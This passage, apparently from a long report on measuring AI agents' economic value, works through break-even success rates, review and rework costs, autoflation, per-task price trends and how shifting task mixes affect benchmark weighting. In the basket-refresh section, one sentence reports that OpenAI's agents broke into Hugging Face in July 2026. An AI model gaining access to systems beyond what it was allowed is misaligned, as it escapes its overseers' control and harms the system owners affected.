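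Failed attempts can multiply the token bill. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and completes one item in four costs $40 per completed item. The cost of checking the agent's work is easy to overlook because a benchmark's hidden tests show immediately whether the agent succeeded. A ticket that is still open has no hidden tests, so a person has to read the agent's change.

Both cost estimates should include the same kinds of costs. An evaluator who counts the cost of reviewing the agent's change should also count the cost of reviewing the engineer's, and the same goes for experiments.

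### The "try once, then fix it" formula

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out such a comparison for the 220 public GDPval tasks. In their scenario, an expert asks a model for the deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. Let *H* be the time the expert needs without help, *R* the review time, *M* the time the model takes, and *w* the chance that the model's work is good enough. The expert always waits and reviews, and with probability 1 − *w* does the task as well, so the expected time is

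$$T_1 = M + R + (1-w)H$$

The same formula works for money, with each time replaced by its cost. *H* averaged 404 minutes, or $361, and *R* averaged 109 minutes, or $86.

GPT-5 produced a deliverable in about 4.5 minutes for about 76 cents, which was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the expert. But the expert must also review the deliverable, which takes 109 minutes and costs $86, and redo the task if the deliverable isn't good enough. GPT-5's win rate against the experts' own work was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for the expert alone. The expected cost is 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307, compared with $361. Counting review and rework therefore reduces the speedup from 90 times to 1.12 times and the cost saving from 474 times to 1.18 times.

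| Model | Win rate | Cost of one attempt | Times cheaper, attempt only | Times faster, try once | Times cheaper, try once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | 5,172 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | 1,265 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | 480 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | 474 | 1.12 | 1.18 |

GPT-4o had by far the cheapest attempts, but using it would have raised the total cost, because experts would have spent 109 minutes reviewing work they rejected seven times out of eight. The model's price hardly matters here, since even a free GPT-5 would have made the work only 1.18 times cheaper.

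### The break-even success rate

Trying the model first saves time when *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* is less than *H*. Rearranging gives the break-even success rate:

$$w > \frac{M+R}{H}$$

The break-even success rate is 27% by time, based on the 109 minutes of review, or 28% if the model's own 4.5 minutes are included. By cost, it is 24%. These thresholds explain the results in the table, since o4-mini's success rate was just above them and GPT-4o's was far below.

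The figures date from 2025, and newer models would win more often. The formula implies that a win rate of 80% would make the work 2.1 times faster and 2.3 times cheaper, assuming that attempts and reviews cost the same as before. A perfect model would make it only 3.6 times faster and 4.2 times cheaper, because someone would still spend 109 minutes on the review. Further savings would have to come from shorter reviews.

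The result of this arithmetic depends heavily on the standard for good work. About four fifths of GPT-5's deliverables were usable if the losses that reviewers called acceptable count as successes. For an employer who accepts usable work, GPT-5 was already about 2.2 times faster and 2.4 times cheaper, provided that reviewers could recognize usable work in the same 109 minutes.

### Why the formula needs the weighted score

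Patwardhan and colleagues put the plain win rate into the formula, together with the average time. This is correct only if the model wins as often on long tasks as on short ones. The time that the expert saves on a task is the task's own length when the model succeeds and nothing when it fails. Averaged over the tasks, that saving is the hour-weighted score *S* multiplied by the average length, so the share of the original time that the agent saves is

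$$S - \frac{M+R}{H}$$

with *M*, *R* and *H* as averages. In words, the net saving is the weighted score minus the break-even rate.

GPT-5's unweighted win rate of 39% gives a saving of 11% of the experts' time. But win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer, so the hour-weighted rate must be lower. With a correlation of −0.1 between hours and winning, it would be about 32%. The saving would then be 4%, and the experts would work 1.04 times as fast, not 1.12. That correlation is an assumption, but it is fairly weak and would still remove most of the published saving.

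An employer can do better by applying the break-even rule to each kind of task separately and using the agent only on the kinds that meet it. Review time usually grows more slowly than task length. If a one-hour task takes 30 minutes to check, the agent has to succeed half the time to break even, while an eight-hour task that takes an hour to check needs a success rate of only about 13%. So it can be worth trying an agent on long tasks even if it fails most of them.

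### Repairs, retries and undetected mistakes

The formula understates the model's benefit in at least two ways. It assumes that the expert starts from scratch after a failure. If the failed draft saves half of the work, GPT-5 makes the expert about 1.7 times as fast. The formula also leaves out the time supervisors spend checking human work, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. If each deliverable the expert produces also needs 109 minutes of review, the break-even rate by time falls from 28% to 22%, and GPT-5's speedup rises from 1.12 to 1.20 times.

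They also calculate what happens if the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. If each attempt has the same chance of success, *w*, this takes 1/*w* attempts on average, for a total time of (*M* + *R*)/*w*. GPT-5 would make the work 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper. GPT-4o would take more than twice as long as the expert alone, because the break-even success rate is the same for every attempt and GPT-4o falls below it.

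Patwardhan and colleagues think this still underrates the models, because an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. But a failure is also evidence that the model can't do the task. In METR's tests, repeated runs of one model on one task usually all passed or all failed. Suppose GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and never on the others. A second attempt would then only add another review, and the expert would work at 0.94 times their speed without the model. If attempts were independent, two tries would bring the expert to 1.21 times that speed. The published averages don't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

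The comparison also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that get through the review. Reviewers rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losses catastrophic, meaning the work could do real harm if someone used it. That is about 1.8% of all its deliverables. The average saving was $54 per task, so if experts overlooked one catastrophic deliverable in ten, an average loss of about $30,000 from each would cancel the saving. A loss that large may be implausible for a spreadsheet, but a bad change to the code that runs a large training job could cost more.

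### Autoflation

The Remote Labor Index has its own measure of cost, called autoflation. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the whole set of projects, when each project goes to the cheapest method that produces acceptable work:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min\left(\text{cost}(H),\ \min_j \text{cost}(AI_j)\right)}{\sum \text{cost}(H)}$$

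Here cost(*H*) is the freelancer's price and cost(*AI_j*) is what agent *j* spent. An agent that failed the project gets an infinite cost, so the formula never selects it.

Suppose a freelancer charged $200 for a project. One agent costs $3 to run and fails, and another costs $5 and succeeds. Autoflation replaces the $200 with $5. The formula leaves out failed attempts, such as the $3 one, and the time someone spent opening both deliverables to find out which one worked. It therefore gives the saving available to a buyer who knows in advance which agent, if any, will succeed on each project.

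The two missing costs were large enough to matter at launch. An average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, and an average evaluation took 11.4 minutes, or $4.18 at the benchmark's average rate of $22 an hour. Generating and evaluating one agent's work on all 240 projects would therefore cost about $1,560. Manus, the best agent, completed projects worth $1,720. If Manus cost as much per deliverable as the average agent, a buyer who tried it on every project would have saved about $160 of the $143,991 total project value, or 0.1%, compared with the 1.2% that autoflation would show for Manus alone.

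Autoflation combines the successes of several agents, which widens the gap. The seven agents in the launch results earned $6,626 between them, so together they can't have lowered the cost by more than 4.6%. A buyer who didn't know in advance which agents would succeed would have had to run and check all seven, which would have cost about $11,000.

Checking took a smaller share of the working time in the Remote Labor Index than in GDPval. It took eleven minutes, or 0.7% of the 28.9 hours that an average project took, compared with 27% in GDPval. Part of the reason is that most deliverables in the Remote Labor Index had obvious flaws, and evaluators could stop at the first fatal one. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as agents improve. Evaluators also had the professional's finished version beside them, which a real client would not have.

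### Bigger budgets in 2026

By 2026, the agents' own costs had become much more important, because the Center for AI Safety had raised their spending limits, most of all for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The table shows how often an agent would have to succeed to justify the old average and the new limits, with $4.18 for checking added to each attempt:

| Spending per attempt | Break-even rate, $200 project | Break-even rate, $600 project |
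|---|---|---|
| $2.34 (average in 2025) | 3% | 1% |
| $50 (limit for most agents in 2026) | 27% | 9% |
| $150 (limit for Fable 5) | 77% | 26% |

The median project cost $200 and the average about $600. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects and Opus 4.8 8.3%, so an agent that regularly spent its whole budget would lose money on most projects.

The limits overstate actual spending, because the Center for AI Safety set them high enough that few projects would reach them. Fable 5's 38 completed projects were worth between $10,900, if they were as cheap as the ones Manus completed, and $22,800, if they had the average price. Once the cost of checking is subtracted, the agent could cost $41 to $91 for each of the 240 projects it attempted before it cost more than it saved. If the budget covers only the model, a full 24 hours on the graphics processor would add $24 at $1 an hour.

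Some of the extra spending paid for the second agent that reviewed each deliverable. The Center for AI Safety says this review improved the work, but people still had to make the final judgement.

### Is the price of a completed task falling?

How an agent's cost changes over time depends on whether the task or the model stays the same. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the cost of running a whole benchmark changed among models with the same score. It multiplies old token prices, collected from archived web pages, by the number of tokens each model used. The token counts matter because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it writes long chains of reasoning.

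Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year among models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. Across all models, it fell almost half as fast. The rate also varied with difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 31-fold per year for models in the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The evidence is thinnest for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to engineering tickets, where the estimate uses 21 prices from 19 models.

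Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, as labs built larger models and let them reason for longer. The questions stayed the same, so the cost of having a person answer them didn't rise with it. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the models constant.

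*The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman, reports an even steeper decline, which Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* summarizes. The lowest cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 13 each year. The decline was fastest for new capabilities, at 66% a quarter (a factor of about 75 over a year), and slowed to 32% a quarter after two years (a factor of about 5). But the five benchmarks test mathematics, science and game puzzles. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the headline comparison uses the cost of answering one multiple-choice question, which has little in common with rebuilding a data pipeline.

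In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracks prices across the whole market instead of following the cheapest model at each level of capability. His index combines 21,024 list prices with an estimate of each model's capability. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The price per completed task is much less certain. Zhu calculated it in three ways, and two show a rise. The third, which he had chosen in advance, shows a fall of 38% a year, with an interval from a 77% fall to an 86% rise. Zhu reported a per-task result in the August version of the paper but withdrew it in November because the data do not establish it.

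The main problem is that Zhu's source counted each model's tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, so he had to apply that count to every earlier month. His per-task data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so he does not treat them as a test of Epoch's estimate. The data do show that the 13-fold rate is not established for tasks in general.

| Estimate | What stays constant | Change per year |
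|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmark score, cheapest model | 13 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, best-value models | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Zhu, per token | Capability, all models with prices | 40% cheaper |
| Zhu, per task | Capability, all models with prices | Anything from 77% cheaper to 86% dearer |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best models | The questions, but not the score | 3 to 18 times dearer |

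### The hourly cost of an agent

Benchmark questions are short, but employers need to know what an agent costs on longer work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord proposes calculating an agent's hourly rate by dividing the cost of an attempt at a task it completes half the time by the hours the task takes a person. If task length and cost both triple in a year, the hourly rate stays the same and the agent remains as competitive as before. If cost grows faster than task length, the agent becomes less competitive.

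METR's total spending can't be used for this comparison, because METR runs each agent until its performance stops improving and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. Ord used a METR chart that shows how long a task each agent could complete at different budgets. An agent's "sweet spot" was the point on the chart where its hourly rate was lowest. Spending beyond that point added less and less to the length of task the agent could complete. The human engineers in the chart cost at least $120 an hour.

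Because all these rates are for tasks the agent completes half the time, they fit directly into the break-even formula. Dividing the agent's rate by the engineer's gives the break-even success rate before any review:

| Agent and task length | Agent's cost per hour of human work | Break-even rate at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
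| o3, at its sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | 292% |

On 45-minute tasks, GPT-5's break-even rate was far below its 50% success rate, and an engineer could have spent up to about 18 minutes checking each attempt before the saving disappeared. On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 cost as much as the engineer and failed half the time. If checking were quick, GPT-5 would still have been worth trying on two-hour tasks for a lab that pays engineers $300 an hour. Even for that lab, o3 would have been too expensive on 1.5-hour tasks.

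Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and expects practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend. His evidence is limited because the chart includes only a few models and he never plots hourly cost against release date. METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, so their costs may be several times too high. Users also don't have to run an agent at the most expensive end of its range. A new model that completes longer tasks at the same small fraction of a person's pay is an improvement, even if its best performance is expensive.

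In a February 2026 reply to an essay by Ord on reinforcement learning, Epoch AI argued that the burden of high running costs may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. If o3's $350 an hour fell fivefold per year, the slow end of the range found by Gundlach and colleagues, it would drop below $120 in about eight months. Tasks that agents could already do can get cheaper even while the longest tasks they have only just become able to do are expensive.

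Weighting by hours gives the most credit for those long tasks. An evaluator can show the cost by reporting the weighted score at several spending limits, such as $5, $50 and $500 per item, with the date and token prices. Gundlach and colleagues also recommend publishing what a benchmark cost to run, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher score came from a better method or a bigger budget.

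### Experiments can cost more than tokens

In AI research, computing hardware can cost much more than the agent. An agent can launch a training run by writing a configuration file and a command, which might take a few dollars' worth of tokens. The run itself costs the same whether an agent or an engineer launches it. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, running 1,000 GPUs for a day costs $60,000.

Testing a finished model can be just as expensive. Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 per task when OpenAI ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At that price, a ticket asking for the result on 100 puzzles would cost $300,000, and the agent's own tokens would add little to the total.

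The invented ticket about the slow training run shows why both sides need the same treatment. The engineer's 12 hours cost $1,920. Suppose that finding the cause also took four test runs, each on 64 GPUs for 2.5 hours, which adds $1,600. An agent needs the same runs, plus $20 of tokens and an hour of review at $160:

| Hardware counted for | Agent's attempt | Engineer | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
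| Neither | $180 | $1,920 | 9% |
| Only the agent | $1,780 | $1,920 | 93% |
| Both | $1,780 | $3,520 | 51% |

Each failure wastes $1,600 of computing time, unless the engineer can use the results of the agent's runs. Leaving out this hardware cost makes the agent look worth trying even if it fails nine times out of ten. If the agent needed eight runs instead of four, the break-even success rate would rise to 96%.

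With larger experiments, labour is a small part of the total cost. Suppose an engineer at $300 an hour spends 24 hours preparing the $60,000 run. The labour costs $7,200, so even a free agent that needed no checking would save only 11% of the total, and it would save nothing if it used 12% more computing time than the engineer. An agent that designs better experiments could save far more than the engineer's pay by reaching the same answer with half the GPUs.

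Most benchmarks can't compare the agent's compute use with the engineer's, because they give the agent a small fixed allowance of hardware or ask it to work from old logs. An evaluator with access to a lab's records can add the engineer's hours and the GPU-hours of the original work to each ticket, then log the GPU-hours of every attempt by the agent. The agent's real cost remains a guess for tickets whose experiments are too expensive to repeat, and those tickets are likely to include some of the most important research.

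## When cheap AI labour changes which work gets done

All the weights so far come from work that people have already done, so they reflect what was worth doing when an engineer had to do every task. A team with a cheap agent finishes its usual tickets faster and also takes on jobs that nobody would have paid an engineer to do. An evaluator must then choose whether the benchmark should contain the old mix of work or the new one, and the two can give very different results.

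### Two baskets, two speed-ups

Suppose a team spends 10 hours a week building ten dashboards and 90 hours debugging. Agents then cut the time for a dashboard from an hour to six minutes but don't help with debugging. The team responds by building 100 dashboards a week, which still takes 10 hours.

| Work | Hours without agents | Hours with agents | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix: 10 dashboards, 90 hours of debugging | 100 | 91 | 1.10 |
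| New mix: 100 dashboards, 90 hours of debugging | 190 | 100 | 1.90 |

Statisticians have the same problem when they measure the cost of living, because people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. A Laspeyres index prices the things people bought in the earlier period, and a Paasche index prices the things they buy now. Here the hours per item take the place of prices. Let *t* be the hours an item takes and *x* the number of items, with 0 for the time before agents and 1 for the time after. The two speed-ups are

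$$\text{old mix} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j}, \qquad \text{new mix} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

A benchmark built from past tickets is a fixed basket of the first kind. So is autoflation, which reprices the same 240 freelance projects. The agents save 9% of the human hours in the old basket and 47% of the hours in the new one.

### When the true gain lies between them

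The team presumably cares about how much more its 100 hours are worth now than before. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this gain in value lies between the two speed-ups.

With agents, the old mix takes 91 hours, so in 100 hours the team could do 1.10 times the old mix. It chose the new mix instead, so the new mix must be worth at least 1.10 times the old one. Without agents, the new mix would have taken 190 hours, so in 100 hours the team could have done 53% of it. The team chose the old mix instead, so the old mix must be worth at least 53% of the new one. The new mix is therefore worth at most 1.90 times the old one.

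This assumes that the team picks the mix it values most, knows how long things really take, and gets 10% more value from doing 10% more of everything. The range also widens as the time savings grow. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer splits the day between documents and pull requests, and the value of the work is the square root of the product of the two counts. If AI halves the time for a pull request, the speed-ups are 33% and 50%, and the gain in value is 41%. If AI makes pull requests five times faster, the speed-ups are 67% and 200%, and the gain is 124%.

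The position of the true gain within the range depends on how easily one kind of work can stand in for another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this for two kinds of work just as it does for labour and compute. For the invented team, the same tenfold cut in dashboard time would have these effects:

| σ | Dashboards built per week | Speed-up, old mix | Gain in value | Speed-up, new mix |
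|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 526 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 5.74 |

Cunningham (2025) tabulates gains of this kind for several sizes of speed-up. The old basket gives the same 1.10 in every row because it doesn't depend on how the team responds, while the new basket increasingly overstates the gain as the team shifts towards dashboards. The invented team built exactly ten times as many dashboards, which corresponds to σ = 1 and a gain of 10^0.1, or 1.26.

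The same formula can estimate a lab's productivity gain from a rise in its output, such as Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. Kwa (2026) calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code makes them 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. The result barely changes with σ, from 2.75 at σ = 0.5 to 2.91 at σ = 2. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The estimate also depends on how wordy AI-written code is and how much of it was unnecessary. Others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions.

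METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people do only because AI has cut the labour they need. These are the worst case for the new basket. If the team had built no dashboards before, 100 of them would still add 100 hours to the new basket, though the team had never thought any of them worth an hour.

The speed-up on the new mix can also be lower than on the old mix when people misjudge what AI does for them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. Suppose agents doubled the time for a dashboard because their work needed so much cleaning up, but the team believed they saved time and built 100 dashboards. The old mix would take 110 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of 0.91. The new mix would take 290 hours instead of 190, a speed-up of 0.66, so the gain in value could be lower than the old mix suggests.

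### How much of the work is new

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, its coding agent. Respondents estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, and experiments that would have cost too much to do by hand. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so if both percentages refer to working time, about 16% of all their work was new.

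More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Anthropic left the phrase open to interpretation, so some people may have taken it to mean work that needs no checking, while others allowed for a light review. Still, an evaluator who counted the full 59% of work that Claude had helped with as work it could take over would get a share at least about three times too high.

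The sample was not random. Sixty-eight responses came from posts in the company's Slack channels, and 64 came from the 207 people the researchers messaged directly (31%). People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to answer. The respondents worked for the company that makes Claude and did not answer anonymously, which may have made them more positive. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the delegation figure in particular is probably out of date.

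The transcripts are only a partial check on the 27%. Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as "papercut" fixes, small improvements that people would normally put off. That category is narrower than new work, and a transcript rarely shows whether someone would have done the job anyway.

As part of its study of staff Claude Code transcripts, METR (2026) asked one staff member about eight pull requests. The person would not have done three and a half of them without AI, and those accounted for about 47% of the estimated unassisted hours. One person's eight pull requests are weak evidence about anyone else, but the share happens to match the invented team's, where the 90 extra dashboards make up 47% of the new basket.

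If new work is this common, people will report that AI increases their speed much more than the value of their work. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both between February and April 2026. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected an even larger gap. It suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys had their current tasks in mind, which would be the new basket. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

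Informal polls can give much larger numbers. In October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated in Slack polls that they worked up to 12 times faster with the latest model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's data, considered these polls very weak evidence and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, since one person's speed-up needn't speed up the whole company, but a new task basket full of extra work that AI makes cheap would widen the gap between them.

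Another approach avoids choosing a basket by asking people what they would give up to keep their agents. OpenAI asked its researchers this in its November 2026 update on research acceleration, and the median answer for three months of access was 40% of the team's headcount. A team that would accept this trade gets at least as much done with agents and 60% of its people as with all its people and no agents. If output is proportional to team size, agents multiply it by at least 1/0.6, or 1.67, which is within METR's range for value. However, the question was hypothetical. The implied gain is also smaller if the last few people on a team add less than the first.

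The mix of work can change a lot at one level and hardly at all at another. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied records from more than 700 software companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After agents arrived, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which companies closed tickets did not change significantly, partly because reviews took longer. A benchmark built from these companies' pull requests would therefore have changed more than one built from their tickets.

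### METR's redesigned experiment

METR ran into the same problem when it tried to repeat its developer trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They submitted over 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. As before, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

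By then, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made working without AI even less attractive. The new developers were only 4% faster with AI (confidence interval from 15% faster to 9% slower), while the returning developers were 18% faster. METR thinks both speedup estimates are probably too low, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most.

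The trial's design also produces a basket of tasks somewhere between the old one, chosen without AI, and the new one, chosen with it, as METR suggests in its survey report. Suppose a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A developer with even odds of losing access to AI should expect it to take 11 hours. If the result is worth 5 hours of the developer's time, the developer would do the task in everyday work with AI but would not submit it to the trial. If the result is worth 15 hours, the developer could submit the task to the trial but would skip it when working entirely without AI.

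A company that timed its own tickets this way would face other problems. Some developers worked on a second task while an agent handled the first, so they found it hard to say how long either took. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the same ticket produced different work.

METR has proposed several alternatives. One assigns whole developers to work with or without AI, so that each group can choose its own tasks. But the study then has to compare the value of two different sets of work, and even fewer developers would agree to go without AI. Another gives everyone the same task, so the mix of work can't change. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design, which randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program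 that trains an existing model further) run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Nobody had to work without AI in the pilot, so people had less reason to refuse. The drawbacks are that the 1.8 figure compares two models, rather than AI with no AI, and that the basket contains a single task. The results of work on a script's running time are also easy to measure, and newer models may have a larger advantage on such work than on work whose results are harder to judge.

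### Keeping, refreshing or linking the basket

A company that maintains a benchmark of its own tickets has to make this choice every year. Suppose the invented team builds a benchmark from its old mix of work and weights each task by the hours a person needs to complete it. In the first year, the best agent completes half of the dashboard tasks and none of the debugging tasks. In the second year, a new agent completes all of the dashboard tasks and a third of the debugging tasks, and the team's work has moved to the new mix.

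| Treatment of the basket | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old basket | 5% | 40% |
| Refresh the basket | 5% | 68% |
| Link the two years | 5% | 59% |

Keeping the old basket makes the two agents directly comparable. But it leaves out work the team started doing because of agents, some of which may be valuable, and the old tickets look less like the team's current work each year. The old basket is still better for estimating how much of a company's previously paid labour an agent could replace.

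Refreshing the basket keeps it up to date but mixes changes in the work with changes in the agent. The first agent would have scored 26% on the second year's basket, so 21 of the 63 points the score gained came from the change in the work, not the agent. The mix of work can also change for reasons unrelated to the cost of labour. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and much of the growth came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A benchmark that followed this shift would give more weight to safety work even if agents had made none of it cheaper.

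Linking the years removes much of this effect. The evaluator runs both agents on the second year's basket, where the first agent leaves 140 hours of work for people and the second leaves 60, a 2.33-fold improvement. The first agent had given a speed-up of 100/95, or 1.05, on the old basket. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2.46, which corresponds to a score of 1 − 1/2.46, or 59%.

More frequent links bring the two index methods closer together. If the time for a dashboard fell to a tenth in ten equal steps, and the team always spent 10 hours a week on dashboards, linking the steps would give 1.23 with the old mixes and 1.29 with the new ones, compared with a true gain of 1.26. But no actual set of tickets has a linked score of 59%, so nobody can check it by looking at the items. Errors compound too, and a link that is 10% too high every year makes the speed-up 61% too high after five years.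 The evaluator also needs access to last year's agent, which the developer may have withdrawn.

New kinds of work are a problem for every version that starts from the old mix. If the team had never built a dashboard before agents, the old basket would show no speed-up on dashboards, and linking would count only improvements made after the first dashboards appeared.

The most informative option is to publish scores on both the old and refreshed baskets, along with the score of last year's agent on the refreshed one. If the scores on the two baskets differ widely, much of the result depends on work the team took up recently. This requires more runs, and some people will quote whichever score suits them, so the evaluator should say in advance what each score is meant to measure.

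### Weighting an item that no person ever did

The refreshed basket contains items with no recorded human hours. The usual solution is to estimate how long a person would have taken, but the estimate can be far from what the item was worth. Epoch AI had language models estimate how many hours pull requests from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days were estimated at more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

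The right weight depends on why no person did the item. If a company releases a new model and needs new tests for it, someone would have written them by hand if necessary, so those tests can be weighted by their full estimated hours. An item that people had passed over because it took too long should weigh less, and their choices limit how much less. Nobody built the extra dashboards when each took an hour, but someone now spends six minutes on each, so each was worth less than an hour and is presumably worth at least six minutes. Kwa uses similar reasoning to set a minimum value for barely useful code. Most people get less than a 25-fold speed-up on such code, so each hour it would have taken by hand is worth at least 4% of an hour of core work.

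These limits leave a wide range for an agent that can build every dashboard but can't debug:

| Weight of each of the 90 extra dashboards | Hours in the basket | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| 6 minutes (the lower limit) | 109 | 17% |
| About 15 minutes (the average if σ = 1) | 123 | 27% |
| 1 hour (the upper limit) | 190 | 53% |

The 15 minutes comes from assuming that the team builds proportionally more dashboards as each one takes less time. The first extra dashboard is then worth almost an hour and the last only six minutes. Cunningham and Whitfill show that Hulten's theorem, a standard approximation in economics, relies on the same assumption. If the assumption holds, the share of the team's time spent on dashboards should stay the same as they become faster to build, which the team can check in its own records. If the share rises, σ is above 1 and the average extra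 dashboard is worth less than 15 minutes, because a larger number of them are worth barely more than the six minutes each one takes.

The lower limit fails if people build things for fun or because their manager wants to see them using agents. The upper limit fails if nobody had thought of the item before, or if the team lacked the skill to make it. The evaluator can sort the items by asking whoever opens each ticket whether they would have done it by hand, and recording the answer before the agent starts. A ticket that sat unclaimed for a year until an agent took it probably belongs with the passed-over work.

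Some items have no human hours because everyone who tried them failed. METR has used rough estimates for such tasks in its time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A weighted score is more sensitive to these errors than a trend, because an error in one large item doesn't cancel out when the evaluator compares this year's score with last year's on a different basket. The evaluator should report the score with and without these items, and keep their estimated hours fixed once the items are in the basket.

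## How far a weighted score shows what share of AI development an agent could take over

A weighted score is only partial evidence of how much of a lab's engineering agents could take over. Suppose an agent completes tickets that account for 25% of the payroll in the lab's basket of tickets. A theorem from economics partly supports the inference that agents could take over a quarter of the lab's engineering, but it holds only for small improvements and doesn't cover work that the basket leaves out.

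### The argument for cost weights

Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, applies to any organization that does several kinds of work. If one kind becomes slightly cheaper to do, total output rises by that kind's cost share (the fraction of total spending that goes to it) multiplied by the saving. With several kinds, the gains add up:

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} \approx \sum_j c_j\, g_j$$

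Here *Y* is total output, *c_j* is the cost share of work of kind *j*, and *g_j* is the fraction of that work's cost that the improvement saves.

A sensible team has already moved its people between kinds of work until the last dollar spent on debugging is worth as much as the last dollar spent on anything else. A dollar freed from any kind of work is then worth a dollar, so an evaluator can weight tasks by spending without knowing what each kind of work is worth in itself.

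Suppose debugging takes 30% of a team's costs and an agent halves the time it takes. The saving is 0.30 × 0.5, or 15% of the total, and the theorem puts the gain in output at about the same figure. That approximation works best for small changes, so it is slightly off for a halving. If the mix of work stays the same, the old budget now buys 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as much. If the team shifts towards debugging because it now costs less, the gain is 23% when the elasticity of substitution is 1 and 30% when it is 2.

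No similar theorem applies to the pass rate. The agent in the invented example passes 80% of the tickets, but those tickets account for only 25% of the payroll. If they became free, the team could do 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as much of the same mix of work for the same money. Using the pass rate as the cost share would give 1/0.2, or five times as much.

The theorem assumes the lab spends its money well. If a lab has too few people fixing its clusters, an hour of that work is worth more than its pay, so payroll weights undervalue it. The cost share also has to be a share of everything the lab spends on research, including hardware. If labour were 40% of that spending, saving 25% of the labour would save only 10% of the total.

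### The limit set by the remaining work

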